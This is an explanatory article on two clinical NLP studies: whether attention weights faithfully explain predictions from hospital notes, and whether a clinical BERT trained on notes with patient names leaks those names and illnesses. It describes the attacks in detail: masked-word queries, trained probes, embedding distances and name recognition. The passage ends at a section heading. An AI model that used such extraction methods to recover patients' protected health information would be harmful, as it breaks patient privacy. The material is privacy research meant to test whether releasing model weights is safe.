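# Sarthak Jain's clinical language research: attention over patient notes and memorization in clinical BERT

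## The hospital records, the models and the two questions

While at Northeastern University, the computer scientist Sarthak Jain co-wrote two studies of neural networks trained on the free text in hospital records. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) examines whether attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word counts in such a network, explain its predictions about patients. *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) examines whether an outsider could recover patients' names and illnesses from a trained language model.

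Jain is the first author of the 2019 paper, which appeared that June at the second Clinical Natural Language Processing Workshop in Minneapolis. The co-authors, Ramin Mohammadi and Byron Wallace, were also at Northeastern. Eric Lehman, of MIT and Northeastern, is listed first on the 2021 paper and Jain second, with a note that they contributed equally. The other co-authors are Karl Pichotta of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, Yoav Goldberg of Bar Ilan University and the Allen Institute for AI, and Wallace. That paper appeared in June at NAACL, the conference of the North American chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which met online that year.

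### Clinical notes and MIMIC-III

Clinical notes are the free text that doctors and nurses write in a patient's electronic health record, alongside structured entries such as lab values and medication orders. They cover symptoms, the reasons for a diagnosis, radiology results, daily activities and the patient's history, and one patient may have hundreds of them, according to *ClinicalBERT* (Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath, 2020). Notes are hard for a computer to process because their grammar is odd, they are full of abbreviations and jargon, and most of a long record may be irrelevant to the question. The records that Jain and colleagues used to predict readmission averaged nearly 3,900 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks).

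Hospitals want predictions from this text mainly so that staff can act earlier. The standard example is readmission, a patient's return within 30 days. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that readmissions cost $17.9 billion and that 76% are avoidable. The discharge summary holds much of the useful information, but doctors may write it after the patient has left, when it is too late to intervene. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested predictions from the first two or three days of notes. Other models estimate a patient's risk of death, likely diagnoses, or chance of complications after surgery.

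Much of this research uses one database, MIMIC-III, which a laboratory at MIT assembled from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports 38,597 adults who entered intensive care there between 2001 and 2012, plus 7,870 newborns. The adults had a median age of almost 66, and 11.5% of their hospital admissions ended in death. The database holds about 2 million notes, along with vital signs, test results and the billing codes that record each diagnosis under ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. All of it comes from the intensive care units of a single hospital, so a finding on MIMIC-III may not hold at a clinic whose staff write differently.

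### De-identified notes, freely shared weights

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) restricts what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with protected health information (PHI), which is health information linked to an identifiable person. They may disclose it only as the law's Privacy Rule permits or with the patient's authorization. Under guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a name in a phone book is not PHI, but a name is PHI when it appears with a diagnosis or even just an indication that a certain clinic treated the person. This matters for language models trained on a hospital's notes, because anyone who learned only that a name appeared in those notes would know that the person was probably a patient there.

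The Privacy Rule stops restricting hospital records once they are de-identified, and it allows two methods. A qualified expert can determine, and document, that the risk of anyone identifying a patient is very small. Alternatively, the hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers and all parts of dates except the year, as long as it has no actual knowledge that someone could identify patients from what is left. HHS acknowledges that both methods still leave a very small risk of identification.

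For MIMIC-III, Johnson and colleagues removed all 18 kinds of identifier from the structured tables. They shifted each patient's dates by a random offset into the years 2100 to 2200, keeping the intervals intact, and patients over 89 appear with ages above 300. Software searched the notes for identifying details using dictionaries and text patterns, and placeholders replaced patients' names. Lehman and colleagues describe the result as free of almost all forms of protected health information (PHI). Some may remain, which is one reason access still has conditions. A researcher must complete a course in research on human subjects and sign an agreement with PhysioNet, which distributes the database. In version 1.5.0 of that agreement, the researcher promises not to try to identify anyone and not to share access.

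Models trained on the same notes have been much easier to obtain than the notes themselves. Researchers typically posted a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for anyone to download without taking a course or signing an agreement, as Lehman and colleagues point out. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, estimated that their whole procedure took 17 to 18 days on one graphics processor, and they released their models because some laboratories lacked the computing resources to do the same. *Hurtful Words* (2020), a study of bias in such models, mentions several that were public by then. Researchers were probably also more willing to share the weights because a file of a hundred million numbers does not look like a medical record. The custodians of the data have since become stricter. In April 2024, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues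 posted guidelines on the page for the successor database, *MIMIC-IV* (2022), under which researchers should treat any model derived from MIMIC as containing sensitive information and share it only under the same agreement as the data.

Those rules apply to notes that have already been cleaned. Hospital staff also have the originals, and a team building a model for internal use might skip the cleaning because it is laborious. The 2021 study examines weights trained on such originals.

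### How attention produces a prediction

Before a network can predict anything from a note, it has to reduce thousands of words to a fixed-length list of numbers. The 2019 study does this with a version of attention, which lets some words count for more than others.

An encoder turns the word at position t into a vector h_t, a list of numbers that represents the word. One of the encoders that Jain and colleagues used is a bidirectional LSTM, a network that passes through the text word by word in both directions, so that h_t also carries information about the words around position t. A small scoring function then assigns each vector a single number s_t:

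s_t = v · tanh(W h_t + b)

Training sets the values of v, W and b, and tanh keeps numbers between −1 and 1. The softmax function turns the scores for all T words into attention weights a_t, which are positive and sum to one:

a_t = exp(s_t) / [exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_T)]

The summary of the note is the sum of the word vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and the prediction ŷ comes from that summary:

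h = a_1 h_1 + … + a_T h_T

ŷ = σ(θ · h)

Here θ is another set of trained numbers, and σ maps its input to a number between 0 and 1, so ŷ can serve as a probability.

For example, the three-word note "worsening heart failure" might have scores of 0, 1 and 2. Softmax gives weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If, unrealistically, each word's vector were a single number, with −1 for "worsening", 1 for "heart" and 2 for "failure", the weighted sum would be about 1.49. With θ equal to 1, the predicted probability would be about 0.82.

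Each attention weight applies to a vector h_t, which in an LSTM already contains some information about neighbouring words. The prediction depends on what these vectors contain as well as on their weights, so the weights alone do not fully explain it. People understandably took them for an explanation, since every word has a weight and a developer can colour the note accordingly, dark for "failure" and pale for "worsening".

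### BERT and clinical BERT

The language model in the 2021 study learns from text without any labels. In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google trained a network to fill in missing words. Their procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage at random. It replaces 80% of those with a mask symbol, swaps 10% for random tokens and leaves 10% unchanged. The network then predicts the original token at every chosen position from the words on both sides. Given "the patient denies chest" followed by a mask, it should assign a high probability to "pain". Training adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable, using 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The researchers also trained the network to predict whether one passage followed another in the source.

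The smaller version of BERT has 110 million weights. To apply it to a task, a researcher adds an output layer and trains the whole network a little further on labelled examples, such as discharge summaries marked by whether the patient returned to the hospital. This step, called fine-tuning, takes little computation compared with the original training.

Researchers make a clinical BERT by continuing BERT's fill-in-the-blank training on clinical notes. On MIMIC-III notes, Huang and colleagues found that ordinary BERT recovered 49.5% of the hidden tokens, while their ClinicalBERT recovered 85.7%. Gains on practical tasks are smaller. Alsentzer and colleagues, who trained a separate model on MIMIC notes, raised accuracy on a test of medical inference from 77.6% to 80.8%, and to 82.7% when they started from BioBERT, a BERT trained further on biomedical research articles. Their models were no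 better than the general ones at finding names and other identifiers in notes. They blamed de-identification, which had left placeholders in the MIMIC notes where the test notes had realistic invented names.

Filling in blanks mostly rewards general knowledge, such as which drugs go with which diseases, but it can also reward recall of one person's details. If a patient's name appears beside "hepatitis" in many notes, a model can reduce its errors by retaining that pairing. Retaining details from particular training records, rather than general patterns, is called memorization. A model trained on notes with real names could in principle memorize the information that HIPAA protects.

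### Measuring a prediction

Both studies report results as AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, a model might give scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients who later return to hospital, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two who do not. The returning patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a returning and a non-returning patient (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

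AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model with a respectable AUC can be of limited use on a ward. Huang and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.714 for predicting readmission from discharge summaries. When they set the alarm threshold so that 80% of alarms were correct, the model flagged only about 24% of the patients who were readmitted.

### Explanations that convince and explanations that are true

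The clinical study of attention grew out of a broader one. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), presented at the NAACL conference in the same month as the workshop paper, argued that standard attention weights do not meaningfully explain predictions and should not be treated as if they do. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights were explanations, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither held consistently across text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. In one negative film review, the network put heavy weight on "waste", but the output stayed at 0.01 when they constructed weights that stressed "was" instead. They limited the claim to a handful of attention designs, mostly on top of recurrent encoders such as the LSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter soon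 disputed it in *Attention is not not Explanation*, in part because the answer depends on what one means by explanation.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. (Goldberg also co-wrote the 2021 privacy study.) A plausible explanation convinces a human reader, while a faithful one accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can be either one without the other. Huang and colleagues displayed one of ClinicalBERT's attention mechanisms over a sentence about heart failure, where the weight fell on "acute" and "chronic", and proposed such displays as a way to interpret predictions. Most doctors would find those words sensible, which makes the display plausible but doesn't show whether it is faithful.

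Asking doctors would not show whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness because people who could recognise the model's true reasoning would not need an explanation of it. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlighted content words and would make better decisions, though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when a decision has serious consequences, such as when a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home is in a similar position. They also warn against demanding perfect faithfulness, which they expect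 no method to reach, and prefer to measure how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task.

The 2019 study examined whether a clinician can read the attention weights over a patient's notes as the model's reasons for its prediction. The 2021 study examined whether a hospital that has trained a model on identifiable notes can release the model's weights without revealing information about its patients.

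## 2019: Do attention weights explain predictions from clinical notes?

Jain and colleagues asked whether attention over clinical notes makes predictions more accurate and whether the attention weights explain those predictions. They found that attention made one kind of network much more accurate, but that the weights did not reliably explain its predictions.

### The tasks and the networks

Three of the prediction tasks use MIMIC-III. For readmission, a network reads every note up to when a patient leaves intensive care and predicts whether the patient will return within 30 days. For mortality, it reads the notes up to hospital discharge, except the discharge summary, and predicts whether the patient will die within a year. For phenotyping, it predicts which of 25 conditions the patient has, such as pneumonia, septicemia or chronic kidney disease.

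The other records come from 7,174 patients who had hip or knee replacements at Massachusetts General Hospital. The network predicts whether complications will bring the patient back within 30 days. The paper lists four tasks in its abstract but five in its body, apparently because the researchers ran hips and knees separately. The surgical test sets include only 75 hip patients and 48 knee patients who had complications, so modest differences in accuracy on them could easily be due to chance.

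Jain and colleagues put the same attention layer on top of three encoders. One was the bidirectional LSTM, and another was a convolutional network that reads windows of one, three, five and seven words. The simplest was a projection encoder, which transforms each word's vector without using its neighbours.

### Attention helps, but word counts do as well

The table shows the usual AUC and the precision-recall AUC for each model. Precision-recall AUC averages the share of alarms that are correct as the model identifies more of the positive patients, and it is the more demanding score when positives are rare. A random ranking would get a precision-recall AUC of about 0.15 for readmission and 0.08 for knee surgery.

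| Task | Logistic regression on word counts | LSTM without attention | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 / 0.29 | 0.63 / 0.22 | 0.71 / 0.30 |
| One-year mortality | 0.82 / 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.29 | 0.83 / 0.47 |
| Knee complications | 0.80 / 0.39 | 0.66 / 0.18 | 0.79 / 0.35 |
| Hip complications | 0.76 / 0.32 | 0.63 / 0.16 | 0.75 / 0.24 |
| Phenotyping | 0.86 / 0.59 | 0.78 / 0.41 | 0.86 / 0.58 |

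Attention raised the LSTM's AUC on every task, by 0.08 to 0.13, but this only brought it level with logistic regression. Logistic regression gives each word a fixed coefficient and adds up the coefficients of the words in the record, ignoring their order. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that attention made the neural models competitive but not decisively better. Anyone can read a logistic regression's coefficients directly, so a hospital that wanted a model with readable reasons could have used one on these tasks and lost almost no accuracy.

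### Comparing the weights with gradients

Jain and colleagues first checked the attention weights against gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a word's input vector changes slightly. They ranked the words in each record by attention and again by gradient, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

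A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. For the LSTM, average tau ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 depending on the task and the patient's outcome. At 0.24, the two rankings agree on about 62% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For the projection encoder, average tau ranged from 0.55 to 0.89. All of these correlations were statistically significant, but with thousands of words in a record, even a weak correlation will be significant.

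The encoders differ because each attention weight in a projection encoder applies to one word, while a word in an LSTM can also affect the output through its neighbours' vectors. The gradient captures this influence, but the word's own attention weight does not. Low agreement is therefore a reason to doubt heatmaps from LSTMs in particular, but it doesn't show which of the two measures is at fault. Jain and colleagues note that gradients also have problems as explanations.

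### Changing the weights while keeping the prediction

Jain and colleagues next used counterfactual tests to examine what the network would have predicted with different attention weights. In the simpler test, they shuffled the weights among the words of a record 100 times, kept the rest of the network unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output.

In the other version they searched for the most different weights that would leave the output almost the same. Writing a for the original weights and a′ for the alternative, the search is:

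maximise JSD(a, a′) subject to |ŷ(a′) − ŷ(a)| ≤ ε

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words, and ε is a small tolerance. For one MIMIC note, whose prominent words included "respiratory failure" and "tracheostomy", the original output was 0.694, and very different weights gave 0.699. Jain and colleagues report that, across all three encoders, predictions stayed the same in a large majority of cases under both kinds of change.

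For example, suppose a note has three words, "intubated", "ventilator" and "stable", which would contribute 1.0, 1.0 and −0.5 to the prediction if each had all the attention. Attention weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 give a total of 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7. Weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 give the same total, 0.1 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.7. The predicted probability is about 0.67 in both cases, but one heatmap highlights "intubated" and the other "ventilator".

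The swap shows that different attention weights can produce the same output. The model could have attended elsewhere and still predicted a high risk, so a doctor who saw the first heatmap would be wrong to conclude that it made this prediction because it attended to "intubated". Jain and colleagues reject this causal reading.

The weights can still change the prediction, since weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 would give −0.2, and a probability of 0.45. The swap also doesn't make the first heatmap misleading about the patient, because both words indicate that a machine is helping the patient to breathe. Clinical notes are full of such repetition. The trained network would not have produced the second set of weights for this note, because its scoring function yields only one set.

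Alternative attention weights are much easier to find for long notes. They have to sum to one and keep the output the same. In a note of 3,900 words, those two constraints leave 3,898 independent ways to adjust the weights, as long as none becomes negative, so a search would very likely find an alternative.

### Borrowing weights from a linear model

The last experiment was new to the clinical paper. Jain and colleagues converted logistic regression coefficients, known as log odds, into attention weights for the LSTM. If β is the coefficient of the word at position t, the weight at that position is the softmax of |β|. Because of the absolute value, a strongly reassuring word gets as much weight as an equally alarming one. A word's score, |β|, is also the same in every context.

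They first substituted these weights into an LSTM trained with its own attention weights. They write that this did not significantly degrade performance on most datasets, which is a reasonable summary of the ordinary AUCs, although phenotyping fell from 0.86 to 0.81. The precision-recall scores look worse, with phenotyping falling from 0.58 to 0.48, mortality from 0.47 to 0.41 and readmission from 0.30 to 0.26, while the surgical tasks hardly changed. So on the three larger datasets, the learned weights contained something useful that the substitutes lacked.

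When the researchers instead trained the LSTM with log-odds weights from the start, it recovered most of the lost performance, returning to 0.56 on phenotyping and 0.29 on readmission, though mortality stayed at 0.42. These weights often differed considerably from those an LSTM learns on its own, so two networks with similar accuracy can produce quite different heatmaps of the same note. Each heatmap might still be faithful to its own network, so this is stronger evidence against using attention to identify what matters about the patient than against using it to explain the model.

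### The objections

Jain and colleagues concluded that treating attention weights as explanations of clinical predictions was unwarranted. Wiegreffe and Pinter were replying to the earlier, general paper, but their reply also applies to the clinical one because both use the same counterfactual tests. They found the comparison with gradients convincing. They objected that the adversarial search detaches the weights from the network that computes them and picks new ones separately for every text, so no single model has to be able to produce them all. They also rejected the demand that an explanation be the only one possible, arguing that the existence of another explanation does not make the one attention offers false.

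Two of their datasets came from MIMIC-III, one for diagnosing diabetes from a discharge summary and the other for telling chronic anemia from acute. They scored models by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Forcing the LSTM to weight every word equally lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia. It made almost no difference on two news datasets, and they argued that such tasks can't be used to test whether attention explains predictions, since the network doesn't need attention to do them.

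They then used the LSTM's attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. For diabetes, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the LSTM's. The LSTM's weights evidently mark words that are useful for a different model's predictions, so they are probably not arbitrary.

Wiegreffe and Pinter built a fairer adversary by training a second network to match the first one's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. For diabetes, it kept an F1 of 0.775 at an average divergence of 0.41, but F1 fell to 0.690 when they pushed the divergence to 0.65. A network for film reviews still scored 0.885 at nearly the maximum divergence, down from about 0.90, so attention was harder to manipulate on the diabetes task. An adversary's weights were also poor guides for the simple network on diabetes (0.503),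 though they worked as well as the original weights on anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that anemia notes contain a few telltale words that are hard to avoid, even for an adversary.

I​n my reading of these results, neither side wins outright.

Networks can make matching predictions with different attention weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful account of a model. But such networks are harder to find than the original search implied, and the learned weights are far from random.

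Lovelace, Hurley and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Prediction of Adverse Outcomes Using Clinical Notes*, made a different criticism, that Jain's team never had people judge the quality of the explanations. Lovelace's team built a convolutional model with attention to predict readmission and death in MIMIC-III, and examined the phrases with the most weight. For readmission, these included liver disease, heart disease and phrases like "multiple admissions". For one patient at high risk of death, the model emphasised "cmo", short for "comfort measures only", which means that doctors have stopped trying to prolong life.

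The complaint is accurate, but human judgement tests plausibility, and Jain and colleagues were testing something closer to faithfulness. Lovelace and colleagues did take the weak correlations for LSTMs seriously, and chose a convolutional network partly because it resembles the projection encoder. That was a reasonable precaution, but Jain and colleagues published no gradient correlations for convolutional encoders, which did no better in their counterfactual tests.

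In *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text*, Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020) offered a more modest defence, arguing that attention can supply plausible rationales for practical use even if it does not fully represent what happens inside the model. Their network predicts sepsis and death from MIMIC-III notes and assigns attention to whole sentences. A physician read the selected sentences one at a time and stopped when ready to predict whether the patient had died. Over 255 cases, the physician read about four sentences per case, or 0.5% of the record, and was right 82.7% of the time. Accuracy was 96.3% for survivors but only 69.2% for patients who died.

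This is good evidence that attention can help a busy reader find relevant passages. It barely tests whether a doctor could catch the model's mistakes, because Feng and colleagues included only cases the model had predicted correctly. They also report no comparison with randomly chosen sentences, so it is hard to know how much attention contributed to the physician's success.

In 2020, Jain worked with Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace on a different approach, which produces rationales that are faithful by construction. One model selects a snippet of text, and a second model makes its prediction from that snippet alone.

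### Later tests on clinical text

Much of the later evidence comes from medical coding, which assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to a patient's record. Explanations are useful here because human coders reviewing a suggested code need to find the passage that supports it. Yet Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, found no earlier study of explainable medical coding that had measured faithfulness.

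They used two measures from ERASER, a 2019 benchmark that Jain and Lehman both helped write. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's prediction falls when researchers delete the highlighted words. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when they keep only those words, so a low score is better. Both measures change the text and let the network recompute its attention, which avoids Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights.

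Edin and colleagues found that attention and gradients often gave high scores to different words, much as Jain and colleagues had found, but that their errors rarely overlapped. They therefore multiplied the two scores, so that a word ranks highly only if it scores well on both. The combination, AttInGrad, was more faithful and more plausible than attention alone. This suggests that attention was a useful but incomplete measure of importance, despite the weak correlations of 2019.

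Attention sometimes highlights words that make no medical sense. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) describe a model that emphasised "and" when assigning the code for a postoperative wound infection. They split the vector at that position into simpler components and found one associated with wounds failing to heal. The model had stored information from the surrounding text there. A highlight like this may be faithful to the computation but still mislead a reader, who sees only the word.

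Results on plausibility depend heavily on the scoring. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) compared the 200 most-attended tokens in three coding models with evidence that medical professionals had marked in 150 discharge summaries. Even when they ignored word position, overlap scores (F1) were only 6.5% to 8.8%, against 37.3% for evidence selected by Google's Gemini 2 Flash. The gap is probably due in part to the number of tokens compared, since the professionals marked only about 13 per code. Gemini's selections also can't explain why the coding models chose their codes, because Gemini was given a code and looked for evidence to support it.

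The same study found that attention did capture much of the information one model, PLM-ICD, needed. When PLM-ICD was given only those 200 tokens, which made up 11% to 16% of the text, its precision fell by 10% on the 50 most common codes and by 25% on the full set. Deleting the most-attended tokens hurt PLM-ICD less than another model, and Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD can extract relevant information from the remaining text. This fits the worked example above, where two words convey the same fact.

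Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) used a more forgiving standard in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, counting how often AttInGrad explanations included at least one word that professional coders had marked. Explanations from the best model, which was trained on marked evidence, did so in roughly 80% of cases, though exact matches were much rarer. A partial match may be enough for a coder who only needs help finding the right part of a long note.

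Two studies tested explanations on hospital time series, such as repeated measurements, rather than on notes. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) reports that attention weighted by gradients was consistently the most faithful method across models and tasks. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) measured comprehensiveness, which is how much a prediction changes when the inputs ranked most important are deleted. Raw attention averaged 0.056 on MIMIC-III with one underlying model, slightly ahead of a standard gradient method at 0.051. With another model it scored 0.005, so the deletions hardly affected the prediction. A hospital that wants to show its doctors attention weights would have to run such tests on its own model.

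## 2021: Can patients' conditions be recovered from a clinical BERT?

Lehman and colleagues trained BERT models and then attacked them to find out whether a hospital could safely share a model trained on notes with real names. In most of their tests, the attacker knows a patient's name and tries to work out the patient's illnesses. The simple attacks revealed little or nothing beyond which illnesses are common. But a few results suggest that BERT can retain names, and perhaps illnesses, when the training text repeats them often enough.

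### Putting names back into the notes

Lehman and colleagues filled MIMIC-III's name placeholders with invented names, drawn at random from US Social Security and census lists, and gave every patient a different last name. Had they used a hospital's original records, they could not have released the data for others to check. Because the last names are random, they don't indicate a patient's age or background, so any link between a last name and an illness has to come from the notes.

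A first or last name appears in at least one note for 27,906 of the 46,520 patients, which is 60%, although the paper gives 61.3%. The attacks on conditions cover only these patients, since a model can't memorize a name that its training text never mentions. Only 0.3% of sentences mention a patient's last name, and about 10,000 of the 77 million sentences contain both the first and last names.

The researchers also needed a list of each patient's true conditions. They made one from ICD-9 billing codes, with 6,841 different codes and an average of 13.6 per patient. Billing codes do not always reflect a patient's actual condition, so the researchers made a second list with MedCAT, a program that finds medical terms in text. It found 2,672 different diseases and symptoms in the notes, with an average of 29.5 per patient.

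They then trained several versions of clinical BERT. Regular Base and Regular Large start from the smaller and larger BERT models, and both were trained on the unmodified notes. Two other models make the attacker's job easier. For Name Insertion, the researchers put the patient's name before every sentence of the notes. For Template Only, they replaced the notes with sentences like "Mr. John Doe is a yo patient with MRSA", one for each condition MedCAT had found in each patient. ("Yo" means "years old", and the age is missing because the text preparation removes digits.) No hospital would train a model on such a list, but an attack that fails against this model is unlikely to work against one trained on ordinary notes.

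### The frequency baseline

Each attack that tries to recover conditions scores every condition for every patient. Lehman and colleagues calculated an AUC for each patient, comparing the scores of conditions the patient had with those of conditions the patient didn't have, and averaged the results. They also reported accuracy at 10 (A@10), the share of the ten highest-scoring conditions that the patient had.

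An AUC above 0.5 can be misleading here because some conditions are far more common than others. Suppose a hospital records just five conditions, which from most to least common are hypertension, heart failure, pneumonia, gout and malaria. One patient has hypertension and pneumonia. Pairing each of these with each of the three conditions the patient doesn't have gives six pairs. If conditions are ranked by how common they are, hypertension ranks above all three, and pneumonia ranks above gout and malaria but below heart failure. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, even though the ranking is the same for every patient and contains no information about this one.

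This ranking by overall frequency, called the frequency baseline, reached an AUC of 0.926 and an A@10 of 0.134 for ICD-9 codes on the real data, and 0.933 and 0.241 for MedCAT conditions. The researchers took the frequencies from MIMIC-III itself, which gave the baseline an advantage, but they thought frequencies from another source would probably be similar.

An attack that clearly beats the baseline probably uses information about the individual patient. Failing to beat it is weaker evidence that the model memorized nothing, because a model might have memorized some patients' illnesses and still get a low AUC by ranking common conditions badly. It is therefore also important to check whether the scores depend on the patient's name.

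### Filling in the blank

The most direct attack uses the task BERT was trained on. The attacker writes the template sentence with a patient's name, masks the condition, and checks the probability the model assigns to each candidate condition. Lehman and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which for a single token is 1 divided by its probability. A probability of 0.2 gives a perplexity of 5, and 0.01 gives 100, so lower values indicate a better fit.

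Averaging over each condition's tokens favoured longer conditions, so the researchers compared only conditions of equal length and averaged the AUCs across lengths. An attacker would find it hard to merge the separate rankings for each length into one.

They also ran the models on the masked condition alone, without the name or the rest of the sentence. The table shows the AUCs for both versions.

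| Model | ICD-9, full sentence | ICD-9, condition alone | MedCAT, full sentence | MedCAT, condition alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular Base | 0.614 | 0.496 | 0.529 | 0.472 |
| Regular Large | 0.654 | 0.560 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Name Insertion | 0.616 | 0.483 | 0.541 | 0.473 |
| Template Only | 0.614 | 0.615 | 0.784 | 0.595 |

With the full sentence, every model beat chance but fell far short of the frequency baseline. The Name Insertion model, trained on notes with the patient's name added to every sentence, scored about the same as Regular Base.

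The Template Only model is the exception. Its AUC on MedCAT conditions was 0.784 with the full sentence and 0.595 without it. The drop may mean that the model had memorized which patients had which conditions. If so, BERT can store these links, at least when its training text contains nothing else.

The drop may also have occurred because the shorter version removes the rest of the sentence along with the name. That includes "Mr." or "Mrs.", which indicates the patient's sex and so makes some conditions more likely than others. Template Only was trained entirely on sentences of this form, so it could have learned which conditions usually fill the blank, whoever the patient is, and done worse without the sentence as context. Regular Large's score also dropped, from 0.667 to 0.530, even though its training text contained so few names that memorized links are an unlikely cause.

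The results for rarer conditions are also evidence against extensive memorization. On MedCAT conditions that fewer than 50 patients had, Template Only reached an AUC of 0.570, compared with 0.794 for the frequency baseline. A model that had memorized individual patients' illnesses should do well on these conditions. However, removing the sentence made no difference to Template Only on ICD-9 codes, so the missing sentence may not account for the whole drop on MedCAT. Some memorization seems likely, but the amount is unclear. Keeping the sentence and swapping in another patient's name would have isolated the effect of the name.

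### Training a probe

BERT's internal vectors might contain information that doesn't show up in its guesses at masked words. To look for it, Lehman and colleagues trained a probe, which is a small second network. They ran BERT on a sentence pairing a patient with a condition, and the probe used one of the resulting vectors to predict whether the patient really had it. This attack requires more prior information, because the probe was trained on 5,000 patients whose conditions were already known.

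The probe evidently scored well on MedCAT conditions by learning from its 5,000 patients which conditions are common. With Regular Base, it reached an AUC of 0.946, slightly above the frequency baseline, though the researchers had calculated the baseline on a larger set of patients. When they removed the name and gave BERT only the condition, the AUC rose to 0.956, and A@10 rose from 0.431 to 0.508. Without the name, the probe did almost as well with ordinary BERT, which had never trained on the notes. Its AUC there was 0.954, compared with 0.918 when the name was included.

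The researchers then trained a separate probe for each of 200 conditions. Each probe ranks patients for one condition, so it can't score well just by favoring common conditions. They grouped the conditions by how many patients had them, with two to five patients per condition in the rarest group and more than 20 in the most common. Average AUCs ranged from 0.439 to 0.577, and A@10 was about zero throughout. The highest average AUC came from Name Insertion, on MedCAT conditions that six to ten patients had. This is weak evidence of a leak because it is one of 24 averages, each based on 50 conditions, and the averages for rare conditions depend on very few patients.

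### Distances between names and illnesses

Simpler language models had already leaked information of this kind. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings*, studied models that give each word the same vector in every sentence. They trained these models on 400,000 consultation notes after removing 99% of the names, to imitate name-removal software that misses a few. They could reconstruct full names by pairing name words with similar vectors, and in the best case 411 of their 600 proposed pairs were correct.

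They also found, to their surprise, that a patient's name lay farther from the patient's own diagnoses than from other diagnoses. They turned this into an attack by guessing the diagnoses farthest from each name. This attack beat guessing the most common diagnoses in up to about 60% of trials, but its accuracy was 15% or less even with five guesses.

Lehman and colleagues ran a similar test on MIMIC-III using cosine similarity, which is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. For each patient, they took the name's average similarity to the conditions the patient had and subtracted its average similarity to the other conditions. They counted a positive difference as a leak. On MedCAT conditions, two versions of word2vec, a fixed-vector method, had differences of 0.013 and 0.015 when trained on the notes with inserted names. The difference was −0.027 for BERT trained on the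 same notes and −0.037 for the Regular Base version of BERT. They concluded that BERT showed no leakage.

That conclusion depends on which direction counts as a leak. A negative difference means patients' names are farther from their own conditions than from other conditions, which is the pattern Abdalla and colleagues exploited. The figure for Regular Base has a standard deviation of 0.015. If that is the spread across patients, as it appears to be, the difference was negative for nearly all of them. The negative sign therefore doesn't rule out a leak, although it might only mean that common conditions lie farther from everyone's name.

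### Recognising names

A model that revealed only who had been a patient would also be a problem for a hospital. Lehman and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from BERT's vector for a name, whether that name had appeared in the notes. The AUC was 0.508 for Regular Base and 0.501 for Regular Large, compared with 0.498 for ordinary BERT, so training on the notes made almost no difference.

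They next gave each model a patient's first name, masked the last name, and measured the perplexity of the correct last name. If a model had memorized names, perplexity should be lower for the 27,906 patients in the notes than for the others. Regular Base was again at chance (AUC 0.503), Name Insertion was barely above it (0.517), and Template Only reached 0.733. With the first name masked instead, the AUCs were 0.510, 0.562 and 0.625.

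The score of 0.733 is the study's clearest evidence of memorization. How common each illness is can't affect it, and because the researchers assigned the names at random, a model that had memorized nothing should score about 0.5. However, the score comes from a model trained on sentences that contained little besides names and conditions.

### Generating text

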